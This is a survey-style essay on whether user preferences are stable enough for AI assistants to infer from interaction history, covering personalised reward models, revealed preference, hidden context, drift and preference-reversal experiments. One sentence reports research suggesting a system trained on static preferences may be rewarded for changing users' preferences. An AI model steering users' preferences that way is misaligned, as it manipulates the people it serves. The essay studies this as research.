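# Whether user preferences are stable enough to be inferred from interaction history

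## What it means for a preference to be static, latent and inferable

Personalisation means adapting a computer system to the person using it. A shop ranks products by what a customer bought before, a video site picks the next clip based on what a viewer finished, and an AI assistant adjusts the length, tone and content of its answers to the person asking. These systems work from an interaction history, the record of what a user has asked, chosen, rated, edited or ignored. Many condense that record into a user profile, which can be a short text, a list of facts or a vector of numbers, and use it to represent the person when the next request arrives.

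Building a user profile from interaction history relies on assumptions about preferences. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) write that much AI research implicitly assumes that preferences exist before a person acts, stay largely the same across contexts, and can be recovered by the right measurement. These are separate claims. A preference is static if it lasts, latent if it exists before the person expresses it, and inferable if past behaviour is enough to recover it. In its full form, the static-preference assumption is that one fixed set of preferences explains a user's choices at all times and in all tasks.

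A preference can lack any one of these three properties and still have the other two. For example, someone learning Portuguese may want full explanations at first and shorter ones a year later, when her Portuguese has improved. Her preference is not static, but she has a definite preference at every point, and it can be inferred from her latest requests.

Now suppose she has never thought about whether a verb table should come before or after the example sentences, and picks whichever version appears first on the screen. She does this every time, so her choices are steady and her history predicts them well. But she has no preference about where the table goes, and swapping the two versions on the screen would reverse her choice.

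Or suppose she has wanted Brazilian and not European Portuguese from the first day, but none of her requests has yet depended on the difference. The preference is real and lasting, but the history contains no trace of it. Even a history with plenty of evidence can be ambiguous. She might write short messages because she likes brevity, is in a hurry or is an expert. *Mind Modeling* (2026) makes the general point that one behaviour can support several competing hypotheses about a user's goals, knowledge and emotions. *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests language models on users who change, could not establish the correct answers from real conversations because one history can fit several sequences of user states. It instead generated the states first and wrote the conversations from them.

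### One fixed vector per user

The standard mathematical model of a user comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw language models into assistants. Lambert (2025) describes the method's three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of which of two answers is better and use them to train a reward model, which scores how good an answer is. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

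The reward model usually takes a form that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y$ and $y'$, the probability that a person prefers $y$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Some inconsistency is therefore built in: a person may pick the lower-scoring answer now and then without contradicting the model.

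With a single $r$ for everyone, disagreement between people disappears into an average. If one user prefers formal answers and another casual ones, the two kinds end up with about the same score, and the model serves neither user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, addressed this by adding a hidden variable $z_u$ for each user $u$:

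$$P_u(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y;z_u) - r(x,y';z_u)\big)$$

The chance that this user prefers one answer to another depends on the gap between the two answers' scores, and the scores depend on who the user is. Their system estimates a probability distribution over $z_u$ from a few of the user's past choices and uses it to score new answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses a more structured version in which all users share a set of scores for qualities such as conciseness or formality, and each user has a set of weights on those scores.

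The variable $z_u$ is indexed by user but not by date or situation, so it treats a user's preferences as the same across both. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) makes this assumption explicit, with one continuous preference vector governing each user. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person an "intrinsic reward function".

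*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the plainest defence of the assumption. It describes a system in which one language model writes a short summary of a user and another answers prompts with that summary in view. The paper assumes that a user's preferences are "relatively stable across interactions and independent of the specific upcoming prompt". It justifies this on grounds of efficiency, since a system can then infer the preferences once and reuse them for many prompts, and a summary in ordinary language even works with models from other companies. The paper concedes that preferences evolve but argues that they stay consistent over the relevant period in content generation, education and dialogue. It cites no measurement to support this, and education is an odd example because a learner's needs ought to change if the teaching works.

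In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a review, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find the same habit across the field. They write that "current approaches treat personalization as a static task", although people's needs change on every timescale, from a single session to years of growing skill. For example, the pipeline in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) extracts stable attributes of the user from real conversations, and the paper leaves for later work how to update them and what to do when they conflict.

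### Letting the vector vary

A small calculation shows how a fixed profile can misrepresent the programmer. Suppose her history holds 100 choices, 70 from coding and 30 from Portuguese lessons, and that she always chose the terse answer when coding and the full one in lessons. Let $z_u$ be a single number representing her taste for brevity, so that a terse answer scores $z_u$ and a full answer scores 0. The model then predicts that she will prefer the terse answer with probability $\sigma(z_u)$, whatever the prompt. The value that best fits her history makes this probability 70%, which gives $z_u \approx 0.85$. An assistant that follows the model will answer tersely in every lesson, even though she always chose full answers there. The model also treats her as having a mild taste for brevity and making noisy choices, when her choices were entirely consistent within each setting.

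This does not quite refute a fixed $z_u$, because the prompt $x$ is also in the formula, and a rich enough $z_u$ could encode "terse for code, full for Portuguese" and never change. The problem arises when a profile consists of a few style weights that apply to every prompt, or when the prompt does not reveal the user's situation. The programmer may type the same question about a database during an outage on Tuesday and out of curiosity on Sunday. Attaching a measure of uncertainty to the profile does not help much either. Lee and colleagues' method widens its uncertainty for a user whose choices spread over several styles, and it would do so for the programmer, although little about her is uncertain once one knows what she is doing. Lee and colleagues list adaptation to the query and to time as future work.

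The obvious fix is to write $z_{u,c,t}$, where $c$ is the context and $t$ is the time. Newer work takes a similar approach. *FleetPilot* (2026) defines the latent preference by user, time and query, treats it as only partly observed, and allows it to change within days or even hours. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the user a preference state that can change at any step, so the agent must keep revising its estimate as feedback arrives.

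Letting $z$ vary leaves less evidence for each prediction. Under a fixed $z_u$, every past choice bears on the next answer. Once $z$ varies, a choice made at work in March may be weak evidence about what the user wants from a lesson in October. Data on individuals is already thin. In PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with language models and their judgements of the answers, users have 5.7 conversations each on average, and splitting those between two contexts leaves fewer than three per context. With a separate $z$ for every choice, the model fits any history perfectly but predicts nothing. Inference therefore still requires a weaker assumption of stability, for example that $z$ moves slowly, jumps rarely, or differs between tasks but holds within each.

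The system also loses some of the efficiency that Chen and colleagues wanted, because it must check whether an old summary still applies. It no longer has a single target, either. If $z$ in January and $z$ in June rank the same two answers in opposite orders, the formula does not determine which ranking should count.

### Context, drift, construction and influence

The programmer's divided taste in answers is a context-dependent preference, one that holds in some tasks or situations but not others. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, similarly contrasts an engineer debugging live code with a student new to programming, and adds that urgency and stress change what the same person wants. *CUPID* (2025), a test of whether language models can infer preferences from past interactions, assumes that each person has different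 preferences in different contexts, whereas an earlier benchmark looked for global ones.

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), however, describes preferences about tone and reasoning style as often stable across tasks, and preferences about topics as more variable. If that is right, a short style profile would carry over from one task to the next for many people. The programmer is a counterexample, since length is a matter of style and she wants the opposite length when the task changes. But she is invented, so her case can't show how common such people are.

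Preference drift is change over time, whatever its cause. The programmer's preferences drift as she learns. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds reflection and deliberate effort as causes, as when someone practises an art form to appreciate it better. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to values, with the deeper layers generally more persistent. The programmer's wish to speak Portuguese may last for decades, while her wish for long explanations may last a few months.

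A system that tracks preference drift also has to distinguish it from temporary exceptions. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark built on long records of real online activity, treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible change. It also separates lasting interests from those that expire with a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation. Under this rule, a system would ignore a single request for a short grammar answer but treat twenty in a row as a possible change in preference. This seems sensible, but the system will notice a real change late because it has to wait for the pattern to repeat.

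A constructed preference is a different problem, because the person forms it while answering or choosing, partly from cues in the question. Kanwal and Tran cite Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, in which people favoured a medical treatment more when it was described by its survival rates than by the equivalent death rates. People also often come to value an option more after picking it, especially when their initial preference was weak. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this to the data used to train reward models. Standard training treats each recorded judgement as a measurement of a preference the person already had, but real judgements range from stable preferences, through weak ones that the question partly shapes, to answers with no preference behind them, which survey researchers call non-attitudes. The programmer's choice between verb tables is a non-attitude,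 but in her history it looks the same as her choice of terse code.

The last failure is induced preference change, which is drift that the system itself causes. Suppose the assistant applies its 70% estimate and gives the programmer terse answers everywhere. After half a year she has stopped asking why things work, and she finds explanations tedious even in her lessons. Her history now confirms the profile. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system trained as if preferences were static may even be rewarded for causing such changes.

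### When a profile is stable enough

No preference is perfectly stable, so the useful question is whether a given profile is stable enough for a given use. A workable test has two parts. Conditioning on the profile should give a better next answer than ignoring it, and an answer no worse than the system would get by asking. If $V$ is the value of the next answer to the user, less whatever trouble it took to get it, the test is

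$$V(\text{profile}) > V(\text{no profile}) \quad \text{and} \quad V(\text{profile}) \geq V(\text{asking})$$

The test applies to one use at a time. "Terse when coding" probably passes for the programmer's next coding question, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds and a question before every answer would be annoying. A six-month-old note on her level of Portuguese may fail when the assistant is about to plan a whole course, because answering one question is much less trouble than taking a course pitched too low. A profile can pass the first part of the test and fail the second, and comparing it only with no personalisation will not reveal the failure.

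$V$ is harder to measure than it looks from the notation, for two reasons. First, the measurement depends on whether value means satisfying the user's request or serving the user's goal. Ziems and colleagues describe a learner who keeps requesting direct answers. A system that gives them satisfies the request, but one that gives hints may better serve the goal of learning. Second, asking users about a preference can create the preference that the question is meant to find.

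Lee and colleagues ran a limited version of the first part of the test on PRISM, comparing how well different methods predict which of two answers a user will prefer. None of the methods asked users about their preferences. A reward model that ignores who the user is predicted 60.1% of choices correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and Lee and colleagues' own per-user method reached 61.8%. Poddar and colleagues' method scored 59.2%, below the model that ignores the user, although they had reported gains of 10 to 25% over earlier approaches on datasets where users' preferences differed sharply.

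The gain on PRISM could be as small as 1.7 points because people's preferences varied from one conversation to the next, or because fewer than six conversations per person were too few to estimate those preferences well. Results on PersonalLLM, a synthetic benchmark, show that poor estimation can be enough to remove the benefit of modelling each user. In the setting where users differ most, the new method scored 95.3% and the model that ignores the user scored 90.4%, while all four older per-user methods scored below 90.4%. The synthetic users' preferences do not change, so those four methods did worse because they estimated the users badly. Prediction scores alone cannot separate the two explanations on PRISM, so the small gain there does not establish that people's preferences are too unstable to be worth modelling.

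## What a history of choices can and cannot reveal in theory

Collecting more data removes some obstacles to inferring preferences from choices, but not others. A system that treats one kind as the other will either stop trying to infer preferences too early or assign increasing confidence to a wrong profile.

### When choices define a preference order

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to infer preferences from purchases. If a shopper buys $a$ when she could have afforded $b$, she reveals that she prefers $a$ to $b$. This works only if her choices are consistent. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who picks $a$ when $b$ is available never picks $b$ when $a$ is available. The strong axiom extends this rule to chains, so someone who picks $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$ must not then pick $c$ over $a$, because no ranking could fit all three choices. In 1967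 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases meets a slightly looser condition, which allows ties, some utility function explains the whole record.

The axioms require a person's ranking to be coherent and to stay the same over time. Suppose the programmer picks drills over dialogues in March, dialogues over news articles in June, and news articles over drills in September. These choices violate the strong axiom, but she may have had a sensible ranking each month that changed as she learned more Portuguese. The violation alone doesn't show whether her preferences were incoherent or changed over time.

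They also depend on what counts as the same option. Her choices of terse answers for code and full answers in lessons violate the weak axiom if the options are "terse" and "full", but satisfy it if a terse answer about code and a terse answer about grammar count as different options. If the date is also part of the description, no option ever comes up twice, so the axiom rules nothing out. Someone has to decide which differences matter before the history can reveal a preference.

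The Bradley–Terry model allows occasional reversals but keeps the fixed ranking. It also makes a testable prediction about how choices between pairs combine. If a user picks $a$ over $b$ 73% of the time and $b$ over $c$ 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by about 1. The scores of $a$ and $c$ then differ by about 2, so the model predicts that she will pick $a$ over $c$ about 88% of the time.

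### Separating preferences from mistakes

Perfectly consistent choices still reveal what a person wants only if she chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without assuming this. They describe a person by two hidden parts: a reward function $R$, which scores actions by how much she wants them, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her reasoning, biases and errors. Together they produce her policy $\pi$, meaning what she would do in every possible situation:

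$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann make an assumption in the observer's favour, that $\pi$ is completely known, so further observation would teach the observer nothing. They prove that any reward function fits $\pi$ when paired with some planner. The proof takes one line: a planner can ignore the reward function and output $\pi$.

The programmer's habit of choosing terse code could mean that she likes it, but her behaviour fits equally well if she wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or if she wants exactly what she does at each moment and never errs. It also fits if she hates everything she does and is perfectly bad at getting what she wants.

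Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these silly ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that reproduces her behaviour has to contain roughly the information in that behaviour, and the silly ones add only a few lines. A realistic explanation has to add much more, such as how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also can't separate a realistic explanation from one in which the signs of both the reward function and the planner are reversed.

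These results differ in strength. It is a theorem that fitting planners exist. The silly explanations and the mirror image are provably simple in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic explanation is much more complex, and support this with informal arguments.

A profile used only to predict which of two answers the programmer will click doesn't need to separate her wants from her errors, because an observer who knows $\pi$ can predict every choice. The separation matters when an assistant should do better than she would herself, for example by warning her about a mistake she makes every week.

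The theorem also applies to stability: since any reward function fits any behaviour, one that never changes can fit behaviour that changes a great deal. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related case in which a person's behaviour shifts after someone manipulates her. Her behaviour is consistent with her being rational and now wanting something new, or with her preferences staying the same while the manipulator overrides her behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore can't establish what a person's preferences are or whether they are stable.

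Inference becomes possible again with an assumption about how wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a mistake and no observation can supply them. People constantly make them about each other. The Bradley–Terry model is based on the assumption that a person picks the better option more often than not and that her errors are random. This assumption rules out the programmer who hates everything she does. It fails when errors are systematic, as with her habit of taking whichever verb table appears first.

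Inferring preferences from choices requires an assumption about how people choose, and a well-chosen situation can make that assumption easier to accept. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and believe Bob's hand is weak, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe his hand is strong. An observer could tell which by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but would still have to assume that she acts on what she knows.

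### Choices pooled across unrecorded contexts

Now suppose that the programmer makes no mistakes and has definite preferences in every situation, but the system doesn't record the situation. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input. Their examples include who is judging, which instructions the judge followed, and the day of the week.

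They prove that a standard reward model trained on such data ranks answers by a version of the Borda count, a voting rule. The Borda count of an answer $a$ is the average probability that it wins against the answers in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons between $a$ and $b$ that $a$ wins, pooled across all the hidden contexts. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to appear.

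The programmer's hidden contexts are like voters with different rankings. Suppose 60% of her comparisons come from coding and 40% from lessons, and she ranks four styles of answer as follows.

| Answer | Rank when coding | Rank in lessons | Average share of wins against the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 1 | 4 | 60% |
| Bare answer with an explanation below it | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| One medium paragraph | 3 | 3 | 33% |
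| Full explanation | 4 | 1 | 40% |

The reward model ranks the bare answer with an explanation below it highest, although this isn't her first choice in either context. The majority's choice is the bare answer alone, which beats each of the other options by 60 to 40. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of ranking as a known defect of the Borda count, which can place another option above one that wins every head-to-head contest.

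The result also depends on which answers were compared. Removing the medium paragraph, which the programmer never ranks above third, changes the winner. The bare answer then comes top, winning 60% of its comparisons to the compromise's 50%.

A compromise that comes second in both contexts may be acceptable. The more serious problem is that comparisons don't record how much a choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants whose mostly wealthy users prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The reward model learns to leave the grant out, which spares the majority a small annoyance but greatly harms the low-income minority.

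The same thing can happen within one person. Suppose that in 98 of every 100 coding requests the programmer would rather not see a warning about backups, which takes her two seconds to read. In the other two she is about to delete live data, and the warning would save her three hours. The comparisons favour leaving the warning out by 98 to 2, but reading it every time would take her about three minutes in total and save her six hours.

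Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking of answers by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings of each answer's value would converge to the right averages if people could give them accurately. Recording the context also helps, since the system can then rank answers separately for coding and for lessons. If a passing mood raises or lowers the value of each answer by an independent random amount from the same distribution, the errors cancel and the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value, but the effect of a task that reliably favours one style over another doesn't cancel.

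A system can at least detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, using a dataset in which some people judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and only 53% on the two combined. For a personal assistant, a similar drop would be a reason to look for an unrecorded context before concluding that the user is erratic, although it wouldn't identify that context.

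### How a model places a user from a few answers

Personal reward models remove one hidden context, the identity of the user. In variational preference learning (VPL), a method from Poddar and colleagues, a new user first answers a few comparison questions. A language model turns each prompt and its two answers into vectors. A second neural network, the encoder, combines these vectors with the user's choices to produce a probability distribution over her hidden variable $z$. The system draws a value of $z$ from this distribution, and the reward model uses it to score each new answer.

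Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log P(y \succ y' \mid x, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $D_u$ is the set of the user's answers and $q$ is the encoder's estimate of $z$. The first term rewards correct predictions of her other choices. The second penalises estimates that stray far from $p(z)$, the distribution assumed before seeing any answers, so a handful of choices can't push $z$ to an extreme without good reason.

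Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on two simulated types of user, one preferring helpful answers and the other honest ones, and kept only comparisons on which the types disagreed. A single shared reward model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while VPL was right 75% of the time. When they reversed a quarter of the new user's answers, VPL still beat the shared model. When they reversed half, the answers carried no information about the user and the advantage disappeared. A programmer who splits her time evenly between two contexts, and has opposite preferences in each, could produce much the same effect if the encoder can't tell the contexts apart.

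VPL can also ignore $z$ and fall back on one reward for everyone. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that this may happen when the data is sparse and the reward model is very flexible. This may partly explain why VPL did slightly worse than a shared model on PRISM's sparse data. The paper's remedy adds fictitious users with exactly reversed preferences, which pushes the encoder to separate users with opposite preferences.

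Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use a simpler design with shared qualities and personal weights, as Lee and colleagues later did. They write user $i$'s score for an answer as

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j\, \phi^j(x,y)$$

Each $\phi^j$ scores one quality of the answer, and $\lambda_i^j$ is the user's weight on it. The PReF method first learns the qualities from a large table of many users' judgements of the same answers. It then keeps the qualities fixed and estimates only the weights for a new user, using ordinary logistic regression. On PRISM, using more than six qualities brought little further gain.

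PReF also chooses which questions to ask. After each choice the user makes, it works out which weights are still plausible, then asks about the pair of answers whose predicted preferences differ most across those weights. About 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 chosen at random. In a test, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. The system learned from the first 15 pairs and personalised one answer in each of the last 15. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's standard answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

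That test required the volunteers' weights to hold only from the first half of a questionnaire to the second. They would have to last much longer to be usable a year later. PReF gives every answer equal weight whatever its date, so shuffling the history would not change the estimate. VPL's encoder also receives no dates. Both methods therefore require the user's preferences to stay the same from the first question until the last use of the profile.

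More recent methods still assume that preferences are fixed, even when they learn continuously. In Qu, Zhang and colleagues' *T-POP* (2026), the system writes two answers to each request, one following its current estimate of the user's taste and one exploring where it is unsure, and asks the user which is better. It then refits the reward model to the entire history, and can freeze the result once the learning phase ends. Qu and colleagues cite a guarantee that the estimate converges to the user's "true preference", which presupposes a single fixed preference. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) states in its limitations section that its method treats the user's profile as static across all tasks and contexts.

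### What drift costs

A simple model shows what happens when the assumption fails. Let $\theta_t$ be the programmer's taste for brevity at her $t$-th choice. Between choices it takes a random step with variance $q$, and each choice gives a reading $y_t$ of it with noise of variance $r$:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad y_t = \theta_t + v_t$$

The system estimates her current taste by averaging the last $n$ readings. The noise in the average has variance $r/n$, so it shrinks as $n$ grows. But older readings measure a taste she no longer has, and this part of the error grows with $n$. The expected squared error is

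$$\frac{r}{n} + q\,\frac{(n-1)(2n-1)}{6n} \;\approx\; \frac{r}{n} + \frac{qn}{3}$$

The approximate error is smallest at $n = \sqrt{3r/q}$. With $r = 1$ and $q = 0.01$, the best window is about 17 choices, and her taste typically moves about as far in 100 choices as the noise shifts a single reading. The table gives the exact errors.

| Readings averaged | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
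|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| 17 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

A system that averages 100 of a user's choices estimates her taste no more accurately than one that uses only the last three. If her taste were fixed, the same 100 choices would give an error of 0.01.

Inference is still possible when tastes drift, but drift limits how much a long history can help. Algorithms that give recent choices more weight improve on a simple average only slightly here, and even the best weighting of an endless history leaves an error of about 0.095. Reducing it further requires more frequent or less noisy readings. The error is therefore largest for light users. If the programmer made one choice a week instead of one a day while her taste drifted at the same daily rate, $q$ would rise to 0.07 per choice, the best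 window would shrink to six or seven choices, and the error would be about 0.27.

These numbers assume that her preference follows a random walk, which can drift arbitrarily far from where it started. If her taste instead fluctuates around a stable level, old choices remain useful as evidence of that level. If it changes suddenly when she changes jobs, the choices she made before then may be worthless, but all her later ones may be usable. Real choices are also yes-or-no decisions, which provide less information than the numerical readings in the model.

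### Users who are still learning what they like

A person's choices can change even though what suits her stays the same. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who discover their preferences by trying things. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options whose average payoffs the chooser doesn't know in advance. In the paper's version, a person requests an option, an assistant decides which option she gets, and she experiences the result. The assistant sees her requests but never how much she enjoyed the results.

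An assistant can easily help a user who already knows what she likes and makes only random mistakes. It supplies whatever she has requested most often, and the total loss from its own early mistakes stays finite however long they interact. If she has to learn what she likes, even the best strategy's total loss keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The assistant can't do better, because it knows no more about the payoffs than she could have found out herself.

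An assistant that supplies whatever a user requests most often can fail badly when the user is still learning what she likes. Suppose grammar drills are always worth 5 to the programmer, and she knows it. Dialogues are worth 7 on average, but the first one she tries is dull and worth 3. If she always picks what has seemed best so far, she goes back to drills and never tries another dialogue. After 50 lessons, her history contains 49 requests for drills. An assistant that takes this as a settled preference will keep supplying drills indefinitely, though they are worth 2 less per lesson on average than dialogues, and a longer history will only make it more confident. Chan and colleagues prove that this failure occurs with positive probability in some problems of this kind.

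The assistant can escape this trap if the person most often picks the option with the best average so far. It can give her every option again from time to time, at a steadily falling rate, and otherwise supply the one she requests most often. Her average loss per round then shrinks to zero, but some lessons will use material she didn't ask for, which a user may not appreciate.

Chan and colleagues also found that people who learn better on their own aren't always easier to help. Someone who repeats an option after a good result and switches after a bad one never settles on one option, so alone she keeps losing a fixed amount per round on average. But when every result is either good or bad, the assistant can infer from each request how the last one went, and together they can match the best possible learner. An assistant may therefore learn more from how a user reacts to each answer than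 from counting what she has asked for, provided it knows how she tends to react.

### Impulses and considered wishes

People also do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person browsing a feed as having two decision-makers, one impulsive and one deliberate. The impulsive one goes on to the next item whenever the current item appeals to it. Otherwise, the deliberate one decides whether to keep browsing. The deliberate one also decides whether to open the feed at all.

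Suppose the programmer watches short clips in Portuguese. Each clip is worth $v$ to her considered self until she has had enough, and nothing after that. It also costs her $W$, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each clip she still wants more with probability $c$, and the impulsive self carries her into the next clip with probability $p$. If opening the feed is worthwhile at all, the expected number of clips in a session is

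$$\frac{1}{1-c} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first part counts the clips she wanted and the second those she watched after she had had enough. Her expected net benefit is

$$\frac{v-W}{1-c} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

With $v = 1.5$, $W = 1$, $c = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$, she watches six clips on average, five of them wanted, for a net benefit of 1.5. If the platform finds more useful clips and raises $c$ to 5/6, sessions grow to seven clips and her benefit rises to 2. If it instead finds more compulsive clips and raises $p$ to 2/3, sessions also grow to seven clips, but her benefit falls to 0.5. The two changes would look equally successful in an experiment that measures only average session length. Raising $p$ further to 0.75 would make her benefit negative, and her considered self would stop opening the feed. Kleinberg and colleagues use this effect to explain why platform changes can steadily raise engagement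 until some users suddenly quit.

This can happen even when a platform is designed only to make users happy, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and even when both selves' preferences stay the same for years. A larger sample would measure average session length more precisely without showing which clips the programmer wanted. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of additional data can help a platform learn which content has which effect. To use what it learns, the platform must also assume that the considered self's preferences are the real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues make this normative assumption explicitly, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that assumptions of this kind can't be derived from behaviour.

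## Experiments and panel studies on how stable people's preferences are

Every inference method described above assumes that people have preferences, even if those preferences drift or people's mistakes hide them. Economists and psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether this assumption is true. They disagree partly about what should count as a preference and partly about facts, and experiments have considerably narrowed the disagreement about facts.

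### Two explanations of changing behaviour

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed an extreme version of stability, in which tastes barely change and barely differ between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their view, when behaviour changes, an economist should look for a change in prices or incomes, broadly understood, before concluding that tastes have changed.

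This seems obviously false of anyone who has acquired a taste for something. Stigler and Becker's answer is that people don't want goods for their own sake. They combine goods with time and skill to produce the things they do want. For example, the music appreciation $M_t$ that a person gets in year $t$ depends on her hours of listening $h_t$ and her accumulated skill $S_t$, which in turn depends on past appreciation and on education $E_t$:

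$$M_t = M(h_t, S_t), \qquad S_t = g(M_{t-1}, M_{t-2}, \dots, E_t)$$

Suppose an hour of Brazilian films costs the programmer $20 in lost earnings. While she struggles with the dialogue, she gets one unit of enjoyment per hour. Once she can follow it, she gets two, so each unit costs her $10 instead of $20 and she consumes more units. She enjoys the films more than she used to, but the value she places on enjoyment hasn't changed.

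Each dose of heroin reduces the euphoria that later doses produce, so a user whose demand for euphoria hardly responds to its price will take more and more heroin even as the euphoria declines. Stigler and Becker explain fashion by a constant desire for social distinction, which different clothes satisfy in different years.

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, but defend it as a research strategy. "Her tastes changed" can explain any behaviour, while an explanation based on prices must be consistent with rules, such as that people buy less of something when its price rises. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), an experiment that borrows their title and framework, randomly changed the opportunities open to some participants and measured their attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence. Participants differed considerably at any one time. Stigler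 and Becker would have to attribute those differences to people's circumstances and histories.

Even if Stigler and Becker are right, their theory gives little support to a static user profile. An assistant's records are about goods, such as films and long explanations, and demand for goods changes as the user's skill grows. In their theory, the desire for something like enjoyment or understanding stays fixed, but it is too general to determine the assistant's next answer.

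Slovic set out the opposing view in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), arguing that people facing a hard choice have no master list of preferences to consult. They work out an answer on the spot, perhaps by starting from a prominent number and adjusting it, or by taking whichever option is best on the most important attribute. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, trace this to people's limited capacity to process information, which often leaves consumers without well-defined preferences. Neither work claims that people construct every preference afresh, and Slovic's examples are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments.

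### When choices and prices disagree

If people consult an existing ranking, two equivalent ways of asking about it should give the same order. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets that had almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, an average gain of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, an average gain of $3.94.

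Participants first saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose the one they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. Someone who prefers the safe bet should give it the higher price, but many people chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot, which is called a preference reversal.

Suppose a participant prefers the safe bet to the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.90 and the long shot at $7. If she is willing to trade at those prices, a dealer can sell her the long shot for $7, exchange it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $3.90. She has lost $3.10 without playing either bet, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Slovic reports that some participants persisted in such answers and could be exploited in this way.

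Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three versions of the experiment. The percentages below follow from the proportions they published.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Pairs of bets | 6 | 49 | 6 |
| Price requested | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
| Bets played for money | No | No | Yes |
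| Priced the long shot higher after choosing the safe bet | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Priced the safe bet higher after choosing the long shot | 6% | 27% | 11% |

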